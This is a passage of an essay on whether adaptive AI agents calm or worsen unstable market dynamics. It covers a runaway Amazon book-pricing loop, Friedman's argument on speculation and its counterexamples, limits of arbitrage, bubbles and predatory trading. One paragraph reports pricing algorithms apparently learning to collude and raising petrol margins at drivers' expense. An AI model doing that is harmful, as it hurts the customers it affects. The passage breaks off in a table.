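# Whether adaptive AI agents dampen or amplify unstable collective dynamics

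## The question, and the feedback loops behind it

When many agents react to one another, their collective behavior can move far from what any of them intended. A share price can keep rising because traders buy in response to earlier rises, and depositors can drain a sound bank because they see others withdrawing their money. Economists have long studied such episodes among people. Software now sets many prices and places many trades, and companies have begun to give this work to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The question here is whether agents that can learn and reason dampen these episodes, making them smaller and shorter, or amplify them. Such adaptive agents, which may be people or programs, change their behavior in response to results, to what they observe, or to what they expect others to do. Most of the evidence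 comes from markets, where researchers have studied and measured this kind of instability longest.

A small case from 2011 shows a feedback loop in a simple form. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. One new copy was priced at $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, at $2,198,177.95.

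Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, which would explain the markup.

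Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, in every round. The price grew by 26.8% a day and doubled roughly every 2.9 days. Ten rounds take a price of $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million, which matches the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Whether prices rise or fall depends on whether the product of the two factors is above or below 1. Had bordeebook also undercut its rival by 0.17%, the product would have been 0.9966, and both prices would have fallen toward zero, halving about every 204 rounds.

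Someone had to stop the loop. On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, and Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was climbing again and had reached $237.19 by April 23. Applying the old factors to $134.97 does not give that figure, so something else may have changed too.

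### Two positions

The bots were barely adaptive, since they changed their prices but never their rules. Neither rule took account of the used copies listed on the same page or whether anyone was buying. The first position is that a cleverer agent would have ended the spiral. An agent able to read the page would see that a million dollars for a $35 book makes no sense, or would at least find that the book did not sell. In a financial market the mistake is more expensive, because those who buy far above an asset's worth are likely to lose money and those who sell at that price are likely to gain. This is roughly the economist Milton Friedman's argument that destabilizing speculators lose money. The more agents recognize this, the sooner one of them bets against the spiral.

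Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, state a version of this as one of two competing hypotheses. Because AI runs on instructions and logic, moving decisions from human intuition to AI should weaken "animal spirits", John Maynard Keynes's name for the spontaneous urge to act without calculating. In their own experiment, language models followed the herd less than finance professionals had, which gives this hypothesis some support. The economist Jon Danielsson describes a mechanism for it in World Commerce Review's *AI and stability*. A financial institution hit by a shock can run or stay. If the shock is mild, it does best to stay and even trade against the shock. When AI engines all reach this conclusion quickly, they limit how far the market falls.

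Hansen and Lee's rival hypothesis is that language models inherit human failings. Developers train them on social media as well as academic research, then often tune them on human ratings, which can reward engagement and persuasion over sound judgment. This may well be true, but better training could remove these failings. The more troubling arguments for amplification would apply however competent the agents were.

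Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) describe one such feedback loop in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. Using a game-theoretic model, they argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe by acting on existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing. The agents act fast and on common data, and each has more reason to run as others run. By Danielsson's reasoning, agents that all stay in the market during a mild shock will all run in a severe one, when getting out first may decide who survives.

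The problem can also arise without a crisis. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical market for insurance or energy in which software agents shop on behalf of customers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a great many agents switch to it at once. The surge leads the seller to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, where the same thing happens. Each switch may serve the customer well, so the problem doesn't come from a foolish agent that could be replaced with a wiser one.

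Hansen and Lee make a related point about herding, which means following others instead of one's own information. Copying early movers can be the best choice if they know more. But once enough people copy, later investors ignore their own information, and the price can drift from the asset's value.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most general account of how adaptation itself might destabilize a group of agents. It treats the group as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to equations. When agents don't adapt, their strategies stay fixed and only their actions and the state of their surroundings change. When they do adapt, a learning algorithm changes their strategies too, which gives the system more ways to become unstable. It can fall into feedback loops or endless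 cycles, jump abruptly from one pattern to another, or become chaotic, meaning so sensitive to its starting point that nobody can forecast it for long. The report's simplest example is Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that stores an estimated payoff for each action in each situation and updates it after every result. A single Q-learner settles on the best policy under modest conditions, but several in the same game may cycle without ever settling.

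Hammond and colleagues also expect an arms race, since agents or their designers have reason to keep adjusting to what the others do. It is less clear how much of this applies to real AI agents. As of 2025, they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems, and most of the work they draw on uses small abstract games and simple learners.

Both camps can agree that capable agents will often notice a spiral. They disagree about which response then benefits the agent. The book story is less reassuring on this point than it first seems, because Eisen reports that after he noticed the spiral, his next thought was how to exploit sellers whose prices anyone could predict to the fifth significant digit.

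### Feedback, fundamental value and bubbles

In positive feedback, a change causes further change in the same direction. In negative feedback, a change provokes a reaction against it. Much of the research on markets studies both with one short equation:

price = (average forecast + dividend) / (1 + interest rate)

The forecast is for the next period's price, and the dividend is the income the asset pays each period. *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments* (Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans, 2019) derives the equation from what traders want to hold. Each trader compares the forecast price plus the dividend with what the share's current price would grow to by next period if it earned interest. The trader buys in proportion to the difference, or sells if the difference is negative. The equation gives the price at which total purchases equal total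 sales.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models as the forecasters, sets the dividend at 3 and the interest rate at 5%. For the price to stay constant, the forecast and the price must be the same number p, so p = (p + 3) / 1.05, which gives p = 3 / 0.05 = 60. This is the fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth based only on the income it will pay. Putting 60 in the bank at 5% would also earn 3 per period. At a price of 120, the dividend yields only 2.5%, so nobody who cares about returns would hold the asset unless they expected its price to rise.

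Measured as distances from 60, the equation becomes

price − 60 = (average forecast − 60) / 1.05

and the positive feedback is easy to see. If everyone expects 80, the price comes out at 79.05. Higher forecasts make higher prices.

The booksellers' rules on Amazon multiplied the price by 1.268 every round, so it was bound to explode. In the asset market, by contrast, the price's departure from 60 is only 1/1.05, or about 0.952, times the average forecast's departure. If forecasters expect the last price again, the departure halves in about 14 periods. The price moves further from 60 only when the average forecast is more than 5% further from 60 than the last price was. Saxena and colleagues therefore call the bar for a bubble quite high. Whether one forms depends heavily on how the forecasters adapt.

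Suppose the last price was 80. Fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to fundamental value, forecast 60. Trend followers, who expect the latest movement to continue, forecast, say, 90. If everyone is a trend follower, the price rises to 88.57, which seems to them to confirm their forecast. In an even mix of the two groups, the average forecast is 75 and the price drops to 74.29, which breaks the trend.

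Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, sets a mirror-image market beside one of this kind:

price − 60 = −(average forecast − 60) / 1.05

The two markets differ only in the sign of the feedback, which is positive in the asset market and negative in the mirror market. Farming works somewhat like the mirror market, since growers who expect a high price plant more, and the large harvest brings the price down. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is 69.52 in the asset market and 50.48 in the mirror market. Saxena and colleagues award forecasters up to 1,300 points a period and nothing for a miss of 7 or more, so a forecast of 70 earns 1,294 points in the asset market and zero in the mirror market. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) put people into both kinds of market in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative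 expectations feedback*, and found that prices settled quickly under negative feedback and swung under positive feedback.

A forecaster in a positive-feedback market loses almost nothing as long as the other forecasters share its mistake. This is a problem for the claim that a learning agent will notice a spiral because it loses money.

A bubble is a sustained rise of a price well above fundamental value, usually followed by a fall. Researchers use different thresholds. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. In theory, a bubble can form without any forecasting error. If everybody expects the price's distance from the fundamental value of 60 to grow by exactly 5% per period, it does, and the rising price makes up for a dividend that is small relative to the price. Economists call this a rational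 bubble. It grows slowly. One that starts at 70 reaches only about 175 after fifty periods.

### Four abilities, three outcomes

The word "adaptive" runs together at least four abilities, and an agent may have some of them and lack others.

The simplest form of adaptation is learning from payoffs, which means doing more of what has worked. It relies entirely on past results, so an agent with few results learns little. A seller of an obscure textbook who makes no sale in two weeks has learned very little, since there might have been no sale at $40 either. In the asset market, agents learn the wrong lesson from their payoffs for as long as the shared error lasts.

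An agent may instead keep several ready-made rules and switch to whichever has done best lately. Profnath might have alternated between undercutting its rival and basing its price on those of used copies. Among forecasters, the trend-following rule does best while a trend lasts, so switching can add trend followers when the market already has too many. It can also return them to the fundamental rule once the trend falters.

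Planning ahead means working out what will happen several steps from now. A bookseller who planned would have multiplied the two factors on the first day. A stock trader who foresees a crash will sell, but one who foresees five more rises before it has a reason to buy first.

An agent can also model the other agents, as Eisen did from outside the market. If profnath had known bordeebook's pricing rule, it could have listed its copy at a price that brought both prices back to a normal level. It could also have listed its copy at $1, waited for bordeebook to follow to $1.27, and ordered from bordeebook, which had no copy and would have had to find one. In the market studied by Saxena and colleagues, one model that appeared to reason about the other agents earned more and made prices more volatile.

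"Dampening" also needs closer examination, because people might want more from a market than smaller swings, such as better outcomes for those it affects. Hammond and colleagues recount that after German petrol stations took up adaptive pricing software from 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which they read as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. This harmed drivers without any spiral. Conversely, a sharp movement can be justified. Hansen and Lee give the example of depositors who withdraw their money from a bank that really is insolvent.

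Predictability is a third outcome, and it need not accompany either of the other two. The price of *The Making of a Fly* was absurd, but anyone who knew Eisen's two numbers could have predicted the next day's price. In a chaotic market, prices can stay within a narrow band even though nobody, including the agents trading in it, can predict where in the band they will be next month.

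## Theory: whether speculators who make money must steady prices

Friedman's argument about destabilizing speculators comes from a 1953 essay on exchange rates. Governments at the time fixed the value of their currencies, and Friedman wanted markets to set it instead. The economist Ragnar Nurkse had concluded from the French franc's history from 1922 to 1926 that speculators would make free exchange rates unstable. *The Antagonists* (Tavlas, 2024) recounts Friedman's answer that the speculators had been right, because other forces were already pushing most European currencies down against the dollar. Friedman also argued more generally that calling speculation destabilizing is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money".

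### Friedman's premises

Suppose a price would alternate between 80 and 120 without speculators, and each unit they buy or sell moves it by 1. Speculators who buy 10 units at the low and sell them at the high change the two prices to 90 and 110, and they earn 20 on each unit. Speculators who do the opposite change the prices to 70 and 130 and lose 60 on each unit. The second group eventually runs out of capital and has to stop trading. The remaining speculators buy low and sell high, which narrows the price swings.

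The conclusion that speculators who make money must steady prices holds only if purchases raise the price and sales lower it by similar amounts at all times. Otherwise a speculator could make money by selling when sales barely move the price, and destabilize it by selling when they move it a lot.

Whether profitable speculators steady prices also depends on who else is trading. The Tokyo Foundation's *An Inconvenient Truth about Financial Markets* (2010) points out that Friedman implicitly had in mind something like a market for apples or cabbages, where speculators buy from producers and sell to consumers. The consumers want the goods and don't care what the speculators are thinking. In financial markets, speculators mostly trade with other speculators, so each has to guess what the others will do.

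Finally, speculators who lose money have to leave the market before they do much damage, and faster than new ones replace them. Friedman did not say how quickly this would happen. According to Tavlas, he expected an exchange rate to overshoot and undershoot repeatedly on its way to a new level.

### Counterexamples

William Baumol published a counterexample in 1957. His speculators cannot recognize a turning point until it has passed, so they buy once a recovery is under way and sell once a decline is. In a slow cycle between 80 and 120, they might buy at 86 and sell at 114 for a good profit. But their trades make both the recovery and the decline steeper. Baumol's other traders respond to how the price has been moving as well as to its level, so a steeper recovery can carry the price further. If they responded only to the level, the speculators would do little harm.

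Telser and Baumol (1959), in *A theory of speculation relating profitability and stability*, argued the matter out, with Lester Telser defending Friedman. The defense works if the demand of the other traders is a straight line that speculation does not shift. Let b be the amount by which one unit moves the price, and suppose speculators eventually sell everything they buy. Add up the squared distances of the price from its average over all periods. Speculation then changes that total by

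−2b × (speculators' profit) − b² × (sum of their squared trades)

If the profit is positive, both terms are negative and prices must become steadier. In the example above, buying 10 units at 80 and selling them at 120 cuts the total from 800 to 200. The formula also shows that the reverse of Friedman's claim is false. Speculators who buy 25 units at the low and sell them at the high push the low up to 105 and the high down to 95. They lose 10 on each unit, yet prices become far steadier.

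A defender of Friedman can also say that somebody in Baumol's market is still losing money. People who buy because the price has been rising are in effect speculating, and the clever speculators' profits come from them. This reply seems fair, but the defender must then explain why those people keep trading.

The straight-line result also has a weakness. Jesse and Radcliffe, in *On Speculation and Price Stability under Uncertainty*, noted that earlier mathematical models assumed that speculators know both current and future demand. Real speculators don't, and the uncertainty matters a great deal. Lien (1984), in *Speculation and Price Stability Under Uncertainty*, added some uncertainty by letting the slopes and positions of the demand lines vary at random, but kept the lines straight.

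Hart and Kreps (1986), in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, found the older counterexamples inconclusive because each relied on either a few speculators with market power or other traders with irrational expectations. In their own counterexample, everybody is rational, has the same information and takes prices as given.

In their market, people trade a storable commodity, such as wheat, and each harvest is 100 units. Demand is ordinary in 99 periods out of 100, and consumers then pay $10 a unit if no more than 100 units are on sale, or $9 if 130 are. In the other period, demand is high, and they will pay $1,000 a unit for any quantity. A warning always comes one period before high demand, but nine warnings out of ten are false. Speculators can store up to 50 units, and three fifths of what they store survives to the next period.

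After a warning, they spend $500 on 50 units. One time in ten, the 30 surviving units sell for $30,000. Otherwise, those units sell for $270 or $300. The average revenue is about $3,246, so this is an excellent investment, even though it usually loses money.

Without speculators, the price is always $10 or $1,000. With them, the price peaks at $1,000 just as often, because consumers will buy any quantity at that price. But after most false alarms, the speculators sell 30 units on top of the normal harvest, and the price drops to $9. This happens in about 8% of periods. The speculators' profitable sales leave the price unchanged and their loss-making sales lower it, so the premise about price impact fails.

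Hart and Kreps admit that they contrived the example. If demand at the peak were less extreme, stored wheat would bring the peak price down, as Friedman would expect. They claim only that profitable speculation can destabilize prices. Still, they think the example captures something real. The press warns of wars, famines and economic upheavals more often than they occur, and speculators may reasonably buy on each warning and sell when the danger passes. Prices would then move repeatedly for no reason an observer could see.

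They find a deeper error in the saying that speculators buy cheap and sell dear. Speculators buy when they expect the price to rise, and it may already be high. Nicholas Kaldor had already shown in 1939 that the stabilizing effect of speculation depends partly on how much the expected price changes when the current price does (cited in Howitt, 1979, *The Role of Speculation in Competitive Price-Dynamics*). If a 10% rise makes speculators expect a price only 5% higher than before the rise, they have a reason to sell, but if they expect one 15% higher, they have a reason to buy.

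More foresight can make speculation more destabilizing, according to Hart and Kreps. They use a very weak test of stability: speculation must not make the lowest price lower than it would otherwise be. Speculation passes if speculators know nothing about future demand and demand in each period is independent of the last, or if they can see the entire future. But for any limited number of periods that speculators can see ahead, even with perfect accuracy, speculation fails the test in some market. In any given market, the amount by which speculation lowers the lowest price shrinks toward zero as speculators see further ahead. An AI agent that forecasts somewhat better than people do may therefore be no better at steadying prices.

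Other counterexamples don't need such unusual demand. Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* covers Friedman's own subject, exchange rates. In it, the same kind of speculator dampens or amplifies exchange rate movements depending on how long a change in the growth of a country's money supply lasts. If the change is temporary, speculators buy the weakened currency because they expect it to recover, which steadies the rate. If the change persists, they sell the weak currency and buy the strong one, which makes the rate more volatile.

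*Price Destabilizing Speculation*, by Banerjee, Jagannathan and Wang, addresses price impact most directly. In its model, a speculator faces two large sellers who set their prices strategically. By combining different kinds of orders, the speculator lowers the price while buying and raises it while selling. This makes prices volatile even though there is no uncertainty about demand or supply. The strategy requires a trader big enough to influence the sellers, so we can infer little from it about a crowd of small traders.

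In several of these examples, the instability does not harm consumers. In the wheat market, they sometimes pay $9 for grain instead of $10, at the supplier's expense. Stein (1987) called the loose connection between stable prices and people's welfare a serious flaw in this literature. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes Stein's own model, in which speculators with private information can destabilize prices and still make a profit.

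### Why arbitrageurs may not bet enough

Even if every well-informed trader pushes the price toward fundamental value, they may not push hard enough. Arbitrageurs buy what is underpriced and sell what is overpriced. In the textbook version, this takes no capital and involves no risk, so they trade until the mispricing is gone. De Long and colleagues ask what happens when the investors who cause the mispricing also create risk. These investors, whom they call noise traders, act on worthless signals as if they were information.

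In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend forever. Investors can always exchange the first for one unit of goods, so its price stays at 1. The second should also be worth 1, but there is only a fixed amount of it, and noise traders misjudge its future price. Everybody buys when young and has to sell when old. The price of the second asset works out as

price = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

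Here μ is the noise traders' share of the market and r is the dividend, which is also the interest rate. ρ is the noise traders' current error about the next price, ρ* is their average error, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The first two terms after the 1 are the effects of the noise traders' current mood and their usual optimism or pessimism. The last term is the discount investors demand because they don't know what the next generation of noise traders will believe.

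Suppose noise traders are half the market, their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interest rate is 5% and γ is 1. The discount is then 0.09, so an asset with no risk in its dividends sells for 0.91 on average. If an arbitrageur buys at that price and the next generation of noise traders is gloomier by 0.1, the arbitrageur will have to sell at 0.86. This risk keeps the arbitrageur's bet too small to correct the price.

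An arbitrageur who could wait for the noise traders' mistaken beliefs to pass would face much less risk. De Long and colleagues find that noise-trader risk is an important deterrent only if those beliefs last about as long as the arbitrageur's horizon, or longer.

They also dispute that noise traders must disappear. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of the risky asset than others do, so they collect more of the reward for bearing risk, even though they created that risk themselves. But they also buy most when other noise traders are buying and the price is high. This bad timing lowers their returns, and either effect can be larger.

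Under the formula for the difference in returns, however, noise traders can earn a higher average return than arbitrageurs only if γ × μ × σ is greater than (1 + r)², which is a demanding condition. In the example above, the product is 0.05 and the threshold is 1.10, so noise traders would earn less on average however optimistic they were. Even a higher average return doesn't guarantee survival. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that noise traders' returns vary so much that almost all of them might end up poor while a few become very rich.

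Their answer to Friedman is stronger on how quickly traders leave the market and how new ones replace them. They cite Stephen Figlewski's 1979 work showing that noise traders might take a very long time to lose most of their money if dividends are also risky, because arbitrageurs then bet cautiously. Friedman's selection process also depends on which strategies new investors copy. If they copy whichever strategy has recently earned more, without allowing for its risk, noise traders either die out or take over in the version of the model with safe dividends, depending on their initial number. If newcomers instead judge strategies by how well off they leave an investor after accounting for risk, noise traders' influence does shrink.

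### Clients who withdraw at the wrong moment

Arbitrageurs also tend to use other people's money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) study what happens when the people who supply the money don't understand the trades. When a fund loses money, these clients see only the loss, which could be due to bad luck or a bad manager, so they rationally become less confident in the manager.

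Their model has three periods and an asset that will certainly be worth 1 in the third. In the first period, pessimistic noise traders want to hold 0.7 worth of it. Arbitrageurs have 0.2 and spend it all, so the price is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and they hold 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.222 units. In the second period, the noise traders either recover their senses, and the price goes to 1, or become more pessimistic and want only 0.6 worth. Suppose they become more pessimistic. The new price is 0.6 plus whatever money the arbitrageurs still have, which depends on the price:

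fund = 0.2 × (a × new price / 0.9 + 1 − a)

The number a measures how strongly clients react to the fund's results. At a = 1 they neither add nor withdraw money, so the fund shrinks only by its losses. Above 1 they also withdraw money. Shleifer and Vishny use a = 1.2, and the two equations then give a price of 0.764 and a fund of 0.164. The same equations give the other rows below.

| How clients respond to the loss | Fund in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Units held (0.222 before) |
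|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the lost money (a = 0) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| Neither add nor withdraw (a = 1) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.222 |
| Withdraw a little (a = 1.2) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.214 |
| Withdraw more (a = 2) | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.167 |
| Withdraw everything (a = 3) | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |

At a price of 0.764, the asset is certain to return 31% by the next period, whereas it could have returned at most 11% between the first period and the second. Yet arbitrageurs with nervous clients now have to sell, even though they know exactly what the asset is worth.

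Whether arbitrageurs dampen or amplify instability depends on the measure. Without them, the price would have been 0.7 in the first period and 0.6 in the second. In every row of the table, the price is at least as close to 1 in each period, so arbitrageurs reduce the error or leave it unchanged. But at a = 1.2 the price falls by 0.136 between the periods, compared with 0.1 without arbitrageurs, because they hold the price up in the first period and support it less in the second.

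Arbitrageurs could keep some cash in reserve, and they do if they think the pessimism is likely enough to deepen. With a = 1.2 and even odds that it deepens, they invest only 0.174 at first. The price starts lower, at 0.874, but falls only to 0.777, and they buy more as it falls. Forced selling is therefore worst after a shock that arbitrageurs thought unlikely.

One objection to Shleifer and Vishny's argument is that withdrawals may be delayed, and some funds forbid them for a year or more. They reply that lenders often demand repayment even before clients do. Another objection is that traders with fresh money might step in, which would also rescue those already invested. Shleifer and Vishny answer that after a very large shock, most of the specialists who understand a market have probably already committed their money, and outsiders lack the experience and reputation to replace them. This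 last claim is about institutions and isn't proved by the model, and it may have been truer in 1997 than it is now.

### Which limits an AI trader would share

None of these models contains an AI trader, but many of the limits come from how a trader is financed and would remain if an AI made the decisions. A lender who sees the collateral fall close to the value of the loan will want the money back whether a person or a program chose the position. Clients would also have trouble telling whether an AI system was unlucky or bad at its job. Shleifer and Vishny expect withdrawals to respond most strongly to losses at young funds with no reputation, and most new AI traders would fit that description. Funds that follow the same strategy also lose clients at the same time, so having many similar AI traders would give little protection.

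Shleifer and Vishny describe a boss who is unsure of a subordinate's ability and closes a losing position before anyone can find out whether it was a good one. A loss limit that automatically stops an AI agent does the same thing. It may be a sensible way to protect the owner but still force a sale at the worst price.

Human arbitrageurs may sell before they have to because they fear the consequences of another loss. A designer could make an AI trader less averse to risk, but if further losses really would lead investors to withdraw money, it would still have a reason to hold back. Shleifer and Vishny also observe that traders who think the world keeps changing rely on fewer past results, and so may abandon a good strategy after a run of losses. An agent that adapts quickly could be more prone to this than one that adapts slowly.

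Stable funding is a more dependable solution. *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, by Hombert and Thesmar, models arbitrageurs who choose their funding in advance, and predicts that those with stable funding recover more strongly after poor results. An AI trader using only its owner's savings, with no loans and no automatic stop, would have this advantage, but so would a person in the same position.

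Shleifer and Vishny accept that arbitrage would work if a very large number of small investors each made a small bet against the error, because none of them would run short of capital. But they say that millions of small investors typically lack the necessary knowledge. AI might change the problem more deeply by giving them that knowledge cheaply. The old argument for efficient markets would then become more plausible, at least if the investors didn't all make the same mistake.

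### What Friedman's argument still establishes

Friedman's argument can be proved under narrow conditions. If the other traders' demand curve is a fixed straight line, speculators as a group cannot both profit and make prices more variable. Outside those conditions, the argument is still a good test of any claim that speculators destabilize prices, because whoever makes the claim has to explain where the speculators' profits come from. The profits come from rare sales at $1,000 in the wheat market and from people who respond to price movements in Baumol's market.

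The two models of limited arbitrage are consistent with much of Friedman's view. De Long and colleagues find that rational speculation always steadies prices in their model, though it cannot fully correct them. Shleifer and Vishny say their model is consistent with Friedman because arbitrageurs make money on average and move prices toward fundamental value. But arbitrageurs who make money on average can still lose heavily on the few occasions when prices are most wrong.

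Friedman's claim is therefore least useful in the episodes that worry people most. It also doesn't imply that a well-informed trader will trade against a mistaken crowd. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012) examines another 1990 model by De Long and the same three colleagues, in which rational speculators can destabilize prices when other traders buy because prices have risen.

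## Theory: traders who foresee the crowd and profit from it

Friedman's speculators profit by recognizing that a price is wrong. A trader who can predict what other traders are about to do can also profit by trading first. Economists have modeled several settings in which this foresight makes prices less stable.

### Buying early to draw in followers

*Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) considers a market with trend followers. In such a market, speculators who receive good news about an asset have a reason to bid its price up further than the news warrants, because the rise will attract trend followers they can sell to.

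In the simplest version, people trade at dates 0, 1 and 2, and the asset pays out at date 3. Good news raises the average payoff from 0 to φ, but the actual payoff also has a random part that nobody can foresee. Arnold and Brunner, in *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders*, describe three groups of traders:

- Speculators learn the news at date 1.
- Passive investors learn it at date 2. They hold α × (expected payoff − price) units, so they sell short when the price is above the payoff they expect.
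- Trend followers hold β units at date 2 for each unit by which the price rose between dates 0 and 1.

At date 2, speculators use the same formula as passive investors. The number α is larger when the random part of the payoff is smaller or when traders mind risk less. β is smaller than α. The asset has no outside supply, so all traders' holdings must add up to zero.

Without speculators, nobody knows the news at date 1, and the price stays at 0. The followers see no rise and don't buy. At date 2 the passive investors learn the news and the price goes to φ, the asset's expected value.

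With speculators, the price must be the same at dates 1 and 2. They can work out the later price in advance, so they would trade without limit on any difference. Holdings at date 2 add up to zero when

β × price + α × (φ − price) = 0

which gives

price = αφ / (α − β)

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the price is 2φ, or 20 when φ is 10. A price of 10 at date 1 would make followers want 5 units at date 2, which the other traders would supply only at a price of 15. Speculators foresee this and bid 15 at date 1, which makes followers want still more. The increases of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20. At that price, followers buy 10 units that will pay 10 each on average, so they can expect to lose 100 in total to the speculators and passive investors who sold to them. The sellers don't sell more because the actual payoff might be high.

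The number of speculators doesn't appear in the formula, so a few would raise the price as much as many would, but only because they can borrow and trade without limit. If speculators were 1% of the traders other than followers, each would need to buy 1,980 units at date 1, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Even the direction depends on timing. Arnold and Brunner added one more trading date and assumed that followers respond only to the latest price movement. With the same numbers as before, the peak prices are:

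| When passive investors learn the news | Last trading date | Peak without speculators | Peak with speculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 2 | Date 2 (original model) | 10 | 20 |
| Date 2 | Date 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Date 3 | Date 3 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle row, speculators make the market steadier. Followers still want to buy at date 2, but speculators can sell to them and buy the units back at the same price at date 3, when the price has stopped rising and the followers have lost interest. This involves no risk, so speculators will do it without a high price. Without speculators, the price first rises at date 2 and the followers push it to 15 at date 3.

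Speculators therefore cause an overshoot only if followers are still reacting to the original rise at the last opportunity to trade. Arnold and Brunner doubt that this can explain long bubbles about distant events, and they think speculation will usually steady prices. Their 2012 paper gives the original model more support. When a second piece of news arrives later, the price may at first move too little in response to the earlier news, but it then moves too far. They also find that if followers never forget past price rises, the price climbs even without speculators, from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and on toward 20. In that case, speculators only speed up an overshoot that followers would have caused anyway.

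### Staying in a bubble

Speculators can also make a bubble worse by declining to end it. Unlike the arbitrageurs in models of limited arbitrage, those in *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) don't mind risk, can wait as long as they like, and together have enough money to correct the price.

The price grows at a rate g, higher than the interest rate r. At first, good news justifies this growth. At a random moment, fundamental value falls behind the price, but overconfident traders believe in a new era and keep buying. Arbitrageurs discover the error one after another over a period of length η, and none knows whether they learned of it early or late. The price collapses once a fraction κ of them have sold.

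An arbitrageur who stays in the market earns g − r more than the interest rate allows, but will lose the bubble's share of the price if it bursts. It pays to sell once

chance of a burst per year × bubble's share of the price > g − r

In equilibrium, the bubble bursts when its share of the price reaches

(g − r) × (1 − e^(−λκη)) / λ

where λ is the rate at which the random moment tends to arrive. Suppose it arrives once in 20 years on average, so λ is 0.05. The price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the interest rate, discovery takes six years, and half the arbitrageurs must sell to burst the bubble. An arbitrageur on the point of selling then faces a risk of collapse of about 36% a year. Staying is worthwhile until a collapse would cost 0.20 / 0.36, or about 56% of the price.

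After three years, half the arbitrageurs know about the bubble and could end it by selling. But each waits about 13 months after finding out before selling, so the bubble lasts just over four years. By then the price is 2.3 times fundamental value, compared with 1.8 times if everybody had sold on finding out. Most of this bubble is due to arbitrageurs finding out slowly, and their deliberate delay in selling adds the last year or so.

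The bubble can persist even though each arbitrageur wants to sell just before the others. In standard models, arbitrageurs who expect a collapse on a certain date sell a little earlier, which brings the collapse forward, so they sell earlier still, until no bubble is left. In this model, an earlier collapse is also a smaller one, which makes staying in less dangerous, so the process stops partway. Arbitrageurs also don't know how much the others know. Half of them know of the bubble after three years, but it would take another three for half to know that half know.

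If arbitrageurs discover the bubble slowly enough, too few of them ever sell to burst it, and it lasts until something else ends it. A public event unrelated to the asset's value can also burst a bubble by giving arbitrageurs a common time to sell. If too few sell, those who sold buy back, and the bubble is stronger for a while. A sudden price drop can likewise either burst the bubble or temporarily strengthen it.

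The theory is more encouraging when traders discover the bubble quickly. If discovery takes one year instead of six, the same formula gives a bubble that bursts after about six months, when it makes up 10% of the price, and arbitrageurs ride it for only about a week. AI traders that read the same data and reach the same conclusion at the same time might come close to this. Similarity among agents, which is dangerous in Danielsson and Uthemann's account of runs, would help here. But traders who learn of a bubble years apart may all choose to stay in it, as some hedge funds appear to have done with internet shares.

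### Selling ahead of a forced seller

In *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005), the predictable trader is one who has to sell, perhaps because a lender has demanded more collateral. Other large traders know this and could buy the assets cheaply, but they can make more money by selling first.

In a numerical example, the price is 100 plus the number of shares that the large traders hold, because long-term investors will take more shares only at a lower price. Two large traders can hold up to 10 shares each. Each starts with 8, so the price is 116. One then gets into trouble and must sell all 8.

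If the healthy trader waited, the price would fall to 108 and then rise to 110 when the healthy trader bought 2 more shares. Instead, the healthy trader sells all 8 of its shares alongside the troubled one, which drives the price to 100, and then buys 10. The price still ends at 110, but it falls 10 below that level on the way. The troubled trader receives 864 for its shares instead of 896, and the healthy trader profits by the difference of 32.

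The predator knows the price will end at 110, but it keeps selling below that because its rival hasn't finished selling. It sells its last share for about 101 and buys it back for about 100.50.

A larger number of predators makes the overshoot smaller. Brunnermeier and Pedersen divided 16 shares, and room for 20, equally among three, nine or 27 traders, a third of whom had to sell. Their formulas give these prices, starting from 116:

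| Predators | Forced sellers | Lowest price | Final price | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 110.0 | 113.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 112.5 | 113.3 | 0.8 |
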